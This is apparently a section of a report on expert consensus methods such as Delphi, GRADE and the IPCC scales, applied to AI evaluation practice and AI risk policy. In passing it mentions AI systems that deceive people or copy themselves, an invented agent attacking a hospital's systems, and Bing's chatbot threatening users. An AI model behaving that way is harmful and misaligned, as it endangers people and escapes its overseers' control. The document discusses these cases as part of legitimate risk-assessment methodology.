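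The Delphi method deals with that pressure by keeping experts apart. RAND developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Organisers send each expert a list of statements to rate, then return an anonymous summary of the group's answers. The experts rate the statements again and can change their minds without the others knowing. Nobody can defer to a famous professor's rating, because nobody knows which rating is the professor's. But the experts don't debate directly, so someone who has misread a statement may never find out unless the organisers pass on comments as well as scores.

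The nominal group technique controls when members of a small group talk. Members first write down their ideas in silence, which prevents the first or loudest speaker from setting the agenda. The chair then goes round the table taking one idea from each person until there are none left. The group discusses the ideas to make sure everyone understands them, and members rank them privately. The technique is good for listing, say, possible failures in a new type of agent test, but a dozen people can't show what a whole field thinks.

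The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s, combines private ratings with a meeting. A panel, typically of nine doctors, reads a review of the evidence and rates a long list of specific cases, such as bypass surgery for a patient with severe chest pain and one narrowed artery. A score of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. The doctors first rate the cases at home. They then meet to discuss how their scores differ, with a chair who does not try to make them agree, and rate the cases again privately.

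A case counts as appropriate if the median score is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. It also counts as uncertain, whatever the median, if the panel disagrees. With nine members, disagreement means at least three score the case 1 to 3 and at least three score it 7 to 9.

Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, but three members think the operation would do more harm than good, so it is rated uncertain. If the member who gave a 3 had given a 4, the operation would have been rated appropriate. Any cut-off produces close calls like this, but the rule prevents the majority's scores from hiding strong opposition by a minority.

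A panel on AI risk could use the same format to decide when a developer should run a human uplift study. Members would rate a set of cases instead of voting on one general statement. The cases would differ in the model's benchmark scores, the strength of its safeguards and whether the developer plans to release the weights.

### Conformity and drop-out

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but each participant sat with a group of people working for Asch, who all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and much less often when one other person answered correctly. Expert panels differ from Asch's participants in many ways, but they answer much harder questions, which gives members more reason to doubt themselves.

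Anonymous voting removes face-to-face pressure, but experts can still conform to the reported level of agreement. The panel for *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), on the use of robots to remove blood clots, voted in three rounds. The organisers dropped any question that reached 80 per cent agreement from later rounds and sent the rest back with the current percentage. A panellist who sees 78 per cent agreement learns that the group is close to the threshold, but not why its members hold their views. Circulating their reasons as well gives panellists arguments that could persuade them.

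Late rounds of voting may change little. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts rated 48 statements about education, and 87.8 per cent of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. Two more statements reached consensus in the third round, after the organisers had added concrete examples. The examples may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the remaining dissenters may have gone along with the majority. The ratings alone don't show which happened, which is another reason to collect written explanations.

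Organisers also have to decide when to stop voting. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until the experts agree, or continue until the answers stop changing. Continuing until the experts agree is the riskiest choice, because it treats disagreement as a sign that more rounds are needed. A study that stops when answers are stable can end with a clear finding that the experts are divided.

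Agreement can also rise because people leave. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) used a panel of 60 experts over six rounds, with participation rates of 64, 70, 48, 53, 46 and 60 per cent. In the fourth round, 98 per cent agreed on a catalogue of common mistakes in testing surgical AI. But only 53 per cent of the panel took part in that round, so those who agreed made up about 52 per cent of the panel.

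Agreement can rise between survey rounds without anyone changing their mind if critics are more likely than supporters to drop out. Suppose 60 of 100 experts support a statement and 40 oppose it. If a tenth of the supporters and half of the opponents drop out before the next round, support rises from 60 to 73 per cent. Experts who don't answer may well agree too, since people drop out of surveys mostly because they are busy. Organisers can check by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the experts who stayed.

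### Different panels, different answers

The result of even a well-run vote depends on who votes. The clearest test of this is to give several panels the same question, as Shekelle and colleagues did in 1998. They used the RAND/UCLA method with three panels for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation (surgery or other treatment to restore blood flow to the heart). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the panels' agreement about which uses were inappropriate was only about 0.5 for each procedure, even though the panels had a similar mix of members. When the mix differs, the results tend to shift predictably, because doctors who perform a procedure usually consider it appropriate for more patients than other doctors do.

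An AI panel should expect a different result if it replaces five academics with five people who work for developers. No mix of members is neutral, so the organisers can't remove this effect, but they can report each group's votes separately to show how much the total depends on the mix.

### What counts as consensus?

There is no standard threshold for consensus. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a reporting guideline for statistical studies of the research literature, calls 75 per cent the most common threshold and uses 80 per cent. Other studies measure how far apart the answers are. In *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), consensus required an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of no more than 1 and a standard deviation of no more than 1.5. The panel counted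 as agreeing with a statement if more than 51 per cent rated it 4 or 5.

Measuring agreement by percentage and by spread can give opposite results. The education experts' ratings of three statements about advanced AI typically had a median of 9 and an interquartile range of 2, so at least three-quarters of the experts must have given a typical statement 7 or more. That would pass a 75 per cent rule, but none of the three statements reached consensus in that study because the ratings were too spread out.

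Readers need to know exactly which rule a panel used, and published accounts can be confusing. The GLOBAL paper describes a 9-point scale on which 1 to 3 means "essential" and 7 to 9 means "non-essential", but then says that an item qualified for inclusion if 80 per cent of ratings were between 7 and 9. Taken literally, this rule would have kept the items the panel rated non-essential. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, but a reader would have to check the original survey to be sure.

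Medicine now has a checklist for reporting such studies. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, developed it through a Delphi process of their own. The copy published by ISMPP, a society for people who work on medical publications, asks organisers to report, among other things:

- whether the steering committee, or whoever managed the process, could also vote;
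- any incentives for taking part;
- anything done to make the process accessible, such as translation;
- when each step took place and how long it lasted;
- any departure from the protocol, and why it was necessary.

All of these apply to AI panels with little change. The question about the steering committee is especially relevant in a small field, where the people who draft the statements often want to vote on them. Like STREAM for benchmark reports, ACCORD improves only how a study is reported. A panel of six friends who set their threshold after seeing the votes could comply fully by disclosing this.

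Advice on how to run a Delphi is harder to find. RAND, which invented the method, describes the existing advice as "thin" in a user manual it wrote more than 70 years later to help fill the gap.

### 121 votes on AI evaluation practices

The most relevant Delphi study for this field appeared in June 2026. Its 121 participants, in four groups, voted over two rounds on which practices AI evaluators should follow, under a preregistered protocol. The study appears to come from Evals-Consensus, which *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as a preregistered Delphi with people from government, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project then launched consensus guidance and a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world.

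The statements probably came from the systematic review in *Evaluation Cards*. Reuel and colleagues turned the 730 recommendations they had extracted into 32 practices for use in a Delphi that was then under way, the same number as in the June study. The practices cover an evaluation's whole life:

| Stage | Example of a practice |
|---|---|
| Design | Define what the evaluation measures |
| Before it runs | Check whether the model could have seen the questions in training |
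| While it runs | Log each run in enough detail to reproduce it |
| Later use | Say when the evaluation needs a new version |
| Publication | Give the evidence for each claim about the results |

Participants reached consensus on 27 of the 32 practices (84 per cent), but on only 73 of the 109 more detailed sub-items (67 per cent). Most people can support "quantify uncertainty", but they may differ over whether every small evaluator must calculate in advance how many test questions it needs. The higher figure therefore overstates how much participants would agree if they had to write a standard that an auditor could check.

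Five practices did not reach consensus. The groups split over piloting an evaluation and over checking that it is ready before it runs. Reuel and colleagues combined several steps in each of these practices, which may explain why people disagreed about them even though both sound uncontroversial. Their readiness practice covers publicly registering hypotheses and decision rules, checking the questions and code, and recording in advance how well the model should do. A participant might think that checking the code is essential and that registering hypotheses in public is a waste of time, but could give the practice only one rating. Their piloting practice combines trial runs with human baselines, which can be expensive. The sub-items let participants judge such steps separately, so they are the better guide to what people objected to.

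The split over piloting also matters for official guidance. The International Network advises evaluators to set aside a few test items for exploring how a model responds, which is a modest form of piloting. Its document does not mention that this advice might be contentious.

The study has several strengths that the Network's document lacks: a protocol fixed in advance, numerical results and separate figures for each group. However, the February digest invited readers to volunteer, and people who volunteer to rate documentation practices may be keener on documentation than most. The underlying review also did not cover the testing of AI agents, although Reuel and colleagues expect most of the practices to apply there. Participants could rate only practices drawn from the literature, and 44 per cent of the recommendations used concerned reporting and transparency, compared with 5 per cent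 on monitoring after release.

### Testing the thresholds

The organisers posted two definitions. "Broad" consensus means that at least 50 per cent of every group is positive about an item. "Strong" consensus means that more than 70 per cent is positive in at least two groups.

Suppose that in the four groups, the shares of participants who are positive about an item are 80, 75, 45 and 40 per cent. The item has strong consensus because two groups are above 70 per cent, but it does not have broad consensus because the other two are below 50. If the groups are the same size, 60 per cent of all participants are positive. The table shows how other rules would treat the same votes.

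| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 50% positive in every group ("broad") | No consensus |
| More than 70% positive in at least two groups ("strong") | Consensus |
| At least 75% of the whole panel (the common convention) | No consensus |
| At least 80% of the whole panel (*GLOBAL* and the robotic surgery panel) | No consensus |
| More than 51% positive, with limits on spread (the software study) | A majority agrees, but consensus depends on how far apart the ratings are |
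| Median of 7 or more without disagreement (RAND/UCLA) | Depends on the other 40% |

The last row assumes that "positive" means a rating of 7 to 9. The item would pass if the other 40 per cent were neutral, but if they were firmly opposed, it would be classed as uncertain under a rule that applies that label when a third of the panel is at each end of the scale. The percentage of positive votes doesn't show whether the rest of the panel was indifferent or opposed, so organisers should publish the negative votes too.

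Pooled percentages also depend on the size of each group. In a panel of 120, overall support would be 66 per cent if the two supportive groups had 40 members each and the others had 20 each, but 54 per cent if the sizes were reversed. The "broad" rule requires support from every group, which prevents the largest group from deciding the result. This is an advantage when one group, such as developers' staff, could easily outnumber the rest.

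The "strong" rule has no such protection. An item with 71 per cent support in two groups and none in the other two would have strong consensus, while an item with exactly 70 per cent support in all four would not, even though most readers would consider the second item much better supported. The organisers could fix this by reserving "strong" for items that have already reached "broad".

"Broad" is a low bar, since an item could pass with half of every group unpersuaded. With about 30 people in each group, an item needs 15 positive votes from each, so one vote can decide whether it passes. Readers therefore learn more from the four percentages than from either label.

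### 272 experts on AI risks

A larger Delphi from the same month, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030, and judged who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. They gave reasons in each round and could read each other's reasons before rating again.

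A consensus rule makes sense for some of these questions, such as whether developers bear primary responsibility for a risk, but much less sense for probabilities. If half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and half put it at 40 per cent, they have no statement to endorse or reject. Where no consensus threshold was meaningful, Saeri and colleagues reported the distribution of answers, so readers can see how much the experts disagreed and not just whether they reached consensus. They also published the data.

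On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. This category includes AI systems that can deceive people, help to develop weapons or copy themselves. The 95 per cent interval, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an average estimate of at least 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues use 10 per cent as a reference level and caution that small changes in wording could move a risk across it.

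The wording is a problem because "catastrophic" covered very different events: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Two experts who both answered 20 per cent may have been imagining different events, so some of the apparent agreement may be only about the number. The scale also seems to have a gap. The level below "catastrophic" stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

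The study's five core researchers declare no competing interests. They say that some panellists who became co-authors may hold positions in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of any one person's interests. That is true for one person among 272, but not for an interest that a large part of the panel has in common, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. A table comparing the answers of people who work for developers, safety organisations and universities would have shown whether this mattered. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the data or their interpretation.

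### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they make separate mistakes than when they make the same ones, because averaging many answers cancels out most errors only if the errors are independent. The correction for repeated runs of a test scenario also works for experts. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between their errors, 272 experts are worth only 4.9 independent ones. Inviting another thousand people would barely help, because at that correlation a panel of any size is worth fewer than five independent experts.

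AI experts may make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, use the same models and often sit on the same panels. Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim as head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, and he also co-wrote the 272-expert study. Stephen Casper co-wrote both that study and the Singapore Consensus document, and the study's acknowledgements thank Anka Reuel for taking part. This overlap is normal in a small field, and all three are obvious people to ask. But readers shouldn't count agreement between these documents as independent confirmation.

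Forecasts offer a way to check, because they eventually turn out right or wrong. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by Benjamin Todd, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd had been more optimistic than most about how fast models would improve, yet he predicted a top score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and models had reached 94 per cent by September.

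Nearly all the groups missed the outcome in the same direction, whereas independent errors would have put some well above it and others well below. A poll of the experts would therefore have produced a confident but wrong answer. Company leaders were the exception and expected slightly too much. This complicates the case for conflict-of-interest rules, because the people with the most to gain from optimism were not far off. But it doesn't mean panels should trust them on safety, where they have an interest in reassuring people.

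Todd's exercise covers one short period of unusually fast progress, and a single surprise of that kind will make many forecasts wrong at once. It also concerns what models can do and how much money companies make, rather than harm. Experts who underestimated capabilities may have overestimated the resulting harm, so raising the 21.5 per cent figure would not necessarily correct it.

Unlike votes about future harm, votes for a practice in the June Delphi also show what participants would accept. A standard needs that acceptance to work, so their agreement is useful even where evidence for the practice is limited.

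Panels that ask about the future could measure how well their members forecast. Most of Saeri and colleagues' estimates can't be scored until late 2030, but organisers could add a few questions that can be scored within months, such as how a new model will score on a named benchmark or how many serious incidents companies will report by a certain date. They could then publish the panel's accuracy on those questions beside its long-range estimates.

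## Making recommendations when the evidence is weak

A panel will have only low-certainty evidence on most questions about AI evaluation. It may still need to give advice, because developers will keep releasing models while researchers run better studies. Medical panels have faced the same problem for decades. GRADE has rules for handling it, but panels often break them.

### From certainty to advice

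Before it writes a recommendation, a GRADE panel fills in a structured form called an evidence-to-decision framework. Meneses-Echavez, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2026) list its 12 criteria in *Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks*. Together they cover:

- how important the problem is;
- how large the benefits and harms are, and how certain the evidence for them is;
- how much people value each outcome, and whether they differ;
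- what resources the action needs, and whether it is worth them;
- whether it would make access or outcomes less equal;
- whether the people affected would accept it, and whether it is feasible.

Panellists using the form in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* rate the benefits from "trivial" to "large", or choose "varies" or "don't know".

Certainty is only one item on the form, so strong evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of one type of inoperable lung cancer, for which high-certainty evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average but has unpleasant side effects. Some patients would accept that trade and others would not, so a panel may recommend the treatment only weakly.

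The handbook advises panels to report costs in natural units, such as nights in hospital, because prices differ so much between countries. A year's supply of one very expensive drug might cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States, six in Poland or 30 in China. An AI panel could report staff time, computing time and days of delay, and let readers work out the cost to a large or small developer.

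These frameworks probably help, though the evidence is limited. Meneses-Echavez and colleagues, who all belong to the GRADE Working Group, cite a study of 66 guidelines in which those that used a framework scored higher for quality, but careful organisations may be more likely to use one. Some users find the forms slow to complete and struggle to tell acceptability from feasibility. In AI the difference is often clear. For example, a developer may be able to give an evaluator access to a model but refuse to do so.

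### What strong and conditional advice ask of the reader

According to *Going from evidence to recommendations*, a strong recommendation means that most informed patients would choose the treatment. A doctor can usually follow it without going through the evidence with each patient. A conditional (or weak) recommendation means that informed patients would vary in their choices, so the doctor has to find out what matters to each one. WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* also calls for involving the people whom a conditional recommendation affects.

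An AI panel could define the two terms in a similar way:

| Reader | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Do this by default and explain any exception | Read the evidence, decide whether the advice suits this model, and record why |
| Evaluator | Include this in every relevant evaluation | Agree with the developer whether it is worth doing |
| Regulator | Consider making it a rule | Consult the people affected before making it a rule |

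A panel deciding whether to recommend a safety test should ask what informed people would want if they did not know whether they would be the developer paying for the test or someone it might protect. In medicine, a panel can ask what most informed patients would choose, because a patient usually gets both the benefits and the side effects of a treatment. Most of the people a safety test might protect are strangers to the developer, so asking only what most informed developers would choose would give everyone else too little weight.

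### Five exceptions

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when the certainty of evidence is low or very low, but allows five exceptions. The medical examples in the table come from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025), and the AI examples are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to life and an uncertain benefit | Give the antiviral oseltamivir for bird flu | Disconnect an agent that is attacking a hospital's systems, even if this may not stop the attack |
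| An uncertain benefit and a known harm | Do not give azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease | Do not publish a whole set of secret test questions in the hope that more people will check them |
| Benefits that seem equal, with one option clearly safer or cheaper | Use antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | Test without an internet connection if a live one seems to add nothing |
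| Benefits known to be equal, with one option possibly more harmful | Avoid certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy | Avoid real pathogens in a laboratory test if harmless ones work as well |
| A possible catastrophic harm | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Do not release the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic |

In all five situations, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its advice wrong. For example, giving oseltamivir to someone with bird flu does little harm if the drug turns out not to work.

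The first and last exceptions will tempt AI panels most, since people can describe almost any severe AI risk as a threat to life. Doctors know that bird flu kills many of the people who catch it and are unsure only about the drug, whereas with AI the danger itself is often uncertain. If a panel could use the last exception whenever someone imagined a catastrophe, it could advise against nearly any release. It should therefore require at least weak evidence that the catastrophe is possible. It should also consider what people would lose if it blocked a harmless and useful model.

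### How often panels go beyond the exceptions

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted GRADE in 2007. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined WHO guidelines from the next six years. Of 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55 per cent) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

Alexander, Brito and colleagues then reviewed those 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016). Only 25 fitted one of the five exceptions. In 33 cases the evidence was better than the panel had said, and 29 were statements so obvious that they needed no grade. The remaining 73, nearly half, should have been conditional.

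Later studies found similar problems in guidelines from the two main US heart associations and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021, *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*) and in Ireland's national guidelines (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023, *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*).

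| Study | Guidelines | Strong recommendations with low or very low certainty evidence | How many of these fitted an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | WHO, 2007 to 2012 | 160 of 289 (55%) | 25 of 160 (16%) |
| Yao and colleagues | US heart associations | 232 of 715 (32%) | 26 of 232 (11%) |
| Yao and colleagues | US cancer society | 122 of 531 (23%) | 40 of 122 (33%) |
| Chong and colleagues | Ireland, 2019 to 2022 | 96 of 151 (64%), including 18 with no studies | About 55 of the 78 with studies (71%) |

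The Irish figures look better in the last column partly because half the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where a threat to life is common. None of the guidelines named an exception, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which one might apply, and they may have judged generously. Readers can more easily challenge a panel that names its exception in advance.

In *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025) found that 73 per cent of 2,303 strong recommendations from US medical societies had evidence weaker than "strong". But that figure includes moderate evidence, which can support a strong recommendation under GRADE. About 40 per cent had weak, very weak or unrated evidence.

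Some panellists have practical reasons for overstating their advice. In interviews for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015), they mentioned politics, doubts about the value of conditional advice, and fear that people would ignore it. The fear is reasonable, since Chong and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often. But if panels label most of their advice strong, readers can't use the label to decide what to do first. An AI panel could instead ask developers who don't follow conditional advice to publish their reasons, which would make the advice harder to ignore.

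Yao and colleagues suspect that panels treat the label "consensus based" as permission to relax the rules. The heart and cancer societies apply it to some recommendations, usually because the evidence is thin. Among the heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 58 per cent of the consensus-based ones were strong, compared with 38 per cent of the others.

But they probably overstate how many of these recommendations were unjustified. One of their examples advises doctors to calculate a heart patient's individual risks and discuss them before a procedure. This advice fits none of the five exceptions, but hardly anyone would defend doing the opposite.

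### Advice too obvious to grade

GRADE calls advice of this kind a good practice statement. *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2016) sets out the official rules. A quick way to recognise one is to ask whether the alternative is absurd or unethical. For example, nobody needs a trial to show that doctors should tell patients with chronic pain about other treatments before prescribing opioids.

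Such advice often has good evidence behind it, but the evidence is indirect and scattered. For example, doctors have reason to tell patients about alternatives to opioids because opioids can kill, the alternatives don't carry that risk, and patients may not know about them. A panel that looks only for a trial comparing patients who were told with patients who weren't will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the certainty of the evidence is very low.

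The label could also let a panel pass off its opinions as obvious, so Guyatt and colleagues set five conditions:

1. The statement is clear and tells the reader what to do.
2. People might fail to do it without the advice.
3. It would do much more good than harm, once the panel has considered every consequence.
4. Collecting the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
5. The panel explains in writing how the indirect evidence supports the statement.

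Treating severe high blood pressure in pregnancy fails the fourth condition, even though it sounds obvious. Good evidence from people who are not pregnant is easy to find, so the panel should collect it and judge how well it applies to people who are.

Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, would drop the label "good practice statement". What seems absurd can vary between cultures, and a panel's lack of time should never determine what kind of advice it gives. The label also covers very different kinds of advice, from how to clean skin before an injection to patients' rights. Norris would keep "recommendation" for advice that needs a systematic review and sort the rest by whether it is based on scientific fundamentals, practical experience, ethics and human rights, or professional norms.

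Nobody has tested Norris's categories properly, but they suit AI evaluation guidance well. For example, the International Network's rule against tuning on the final test items would go in a different category from its suggested size for the tuning set, because the rule follows from basic statistics and the size comes from practical experience.

### Why agreement on AI evaluation came easily

Much existing guidance for AI evaluators consists of good practice statements, as the table shows.

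| Advice | Good practice statement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the evaluation measures | Yes, if it says what the definition must include | Nobody can interpret a score for an undefined ability |
| Log each run in enough detail to reproduce it | Usually | Logging is cheap at the time and impossible afterwards |
| Give the evidence for each claim | Yes | The alternative is to ask readers to take the claim on trust |
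| Register hypotheses publicly before the test | No | It takes time and could reveal an unreleased product |
| Compare the model with human experts | No | It can be expensive, and some decisions do not need it |
| Have an outside body repeat the test | No | It could delay a release, and its benefits are uncertain |

This helps explain why participants in the June 2026 Delphi agreed on most of the practices. Most people can support defining what you measure, because it takes few resources and the alternative is hard to defend. The piloting and readiness practices that the groups disagreed on included steps that take more resources.

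Obvious advice can still be worth publishing, because evaluators need reminding: Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from nearly all the public results they examined. But "define what you are measuring" does not specify what an evaluator should write down, so it fails the first of GRADE's conditions. Adding this detail may reduce agreement, as it did when the Delphi moved from practices to sub-items. A panel should also not treat easy agreement on good practice as a sign that the field agrees about burdensome measures.

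### How much evidence should AI policy need?

Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no policy, and its writing group includes Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, leading figures on opposite sides of the dispute about what to do.

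Bommasani (2025) wants policy to rest on rigorous evidence, which he defines as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, he and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of AI's risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for research on AI's marginal risk.

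The best argument for this position is that big rules are hard to undo. Suppose a government requires a licence for every large model because of a danger that later proves minor. By then, companies will have reorganised around the licence, officials' jobs will depend on it, and the money and political attention will not have gone to a more serious risk. NIH's 1984 advice on cholesterol carried a similar risk. Bommasani acknowledges that evidence can be slow and that governments sometimes act without consulting scientists. He proposes pursuing evidence and consensus "aggressively" so that governments don't have to act without scientists' advice.

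Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply to the 2024 article by arguing that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a record of past harms can't include a disaster that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights made it easier to dismiss warnings before it exploded.

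They also warn that companies can use demands for proof to delay regulation, as in the tobacco debate. In 1965, a doctor urged the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related danger called information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by submitting large volumes of complex information. A regulator that demands more evidence may become more dependent on the companies that hold it.

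Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell draw a useful distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Because process rules produce evidence, a lack of it is a reason to adopt them. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the three researchers reviewed had fully required independent risk assessments.

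Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that five of the 2024 article's authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the article favours a registry, incident reporting and more evaluation, though it gives regulators no particular role in them. The remaining dispute is largely about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence before anyone has shown that the risks are real.

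Casper and his co-authors have the better argument on that question, since it makes little sense to demand strong evidence for a rule whose purpose is to collect evidence. Their claim that the downside of unnecessary paperwork is "practically negligible" is less convincing. It may be true of registering a model, but an outside assessment can take weeks of skilled work. For rules that are expensive and hard to reverse, Bommasani's high standard is a sensible default, with an exception, like GRADE's, for when some evidence points to a possible catastrophe.

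### One question, three defensible answers

Suppose a panel is considering whether developers should have an outside body repeat their automated tests for biological and cyber misuse before releasing a new leading model. No study seems to have examined whether this prevents harm. The closest evidence is Reuel and colleagues' finding that different organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same test, but their comparisons were not limited to tests of dangerous abilities. Certainty that repeating the tests would uncover important errors is therefore low, and certainty that it would prevent harm is very low.

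| Criterion | Possible judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Yes | The tests inform decisions about severe risks |
| Benefits | Don't know | An outside body might catch a serious mistake or repeat it |
| Harms | Small to moderate | Possible delay, leaks and false reassurance |
| Certainty | Very low | No direct studies |
| Values | Important differences | People disagree about how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth |
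| Resources | Varies | Rerunning a benchmark is fairly cheap, but work on elicitation can take weeks |
| Equity | Probably worse for small developers | They have fewer staff and less money |
| Acceptability | Probably yes for large developers | Several already accept outside testing |
| Feasibility | Probably yes for a few models | Qualified evaluators are scarce |

On acceptability, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have voluntary testing arrangements with the US government.

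The case for repeating tests depends heavily on cost, as an example with invented numbers shows. If repeating the tests costs $500,000 and the disaster in question would cost $10 billion, the repetition must lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 20,000 to pay for itself. If it also delays the release, at a cost of $50 million, it must lower the chance by about 1 in 200. No study can currently show whether either reduction is realistic, so panel members who have read the same evidence can reasonably disagree.

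One panel might make a strong recommendation because it concludes that evaluators can repeat the tests while the developer prepares for release, with little or no delay. It could use GRADE's first exception, which covers a threat to life, an uncertain benefit and a small downside. It would have to name the exception and limit its advice to models with some evidence of dangerous ability.

A second panel might expect delays, especially for smaller developers competing for the same few evaluators. It could then make a conditional recommendation to repeat evaluations mainly when a model scores close to a danger threshold or the developer has used a new testing method.

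**No recommendation for or against.** A third panel might worry that an outside body repeating an evaluation with the same flawed benchmark would only make people more confident in a wrong answer. It could recommend repeating evaluations only as part of research. Developers would choose releases at random for outside testing, and researchers would record how often the results changed a decision. GRADE encourages panels to give advice where they can, because readers have to decide with or without it.

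For the few largest developers, the strong recommendation looks the most defensible, provided the tests can run in parallel with other work. These developers can easily afford the cost, and a mistake about a dangerous model could be very hard to reverse once the model is public. The same reasoning would not justify a strong recommendation to repeat a human uplift study like Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, because the delay would be much longer and the panel could regret it far more.

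## Wording how certain the panel is

A GRADE label shows how far to trust a finding. It doesn't give the probability of an event, but many of the questions governments ask about AI concern events that haven't happened yet. The IPCC, the international panel on climate science, has the best-developed alternative, which uses one scale for confidence in a finding and another for the likelihood of an outcome.

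### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to start by rating the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The IPCC's earlier guidance defined agreement as how far the literature concurs, which is different from the share of a panel that endorses a statement. The two ratings determine what authors may print:

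| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

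Confidence is a qualitative judgement, not a probability. It has five levels, from very low to very high, and increases towards the top right of the table. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, which would include much of AI risk, and should explain why they are reporting them.

Likelihood words stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
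|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The choice of scale depends on how much the panel knows. If the panel knows only the direction of a change or its rough size, it may give a confidence level but not a probability. If it can give a range, it should attach a likelihood where possible. It may give the likelihood of a specific event only when its confidence is high or very high. If it barely understands the process, it should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. It should never use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

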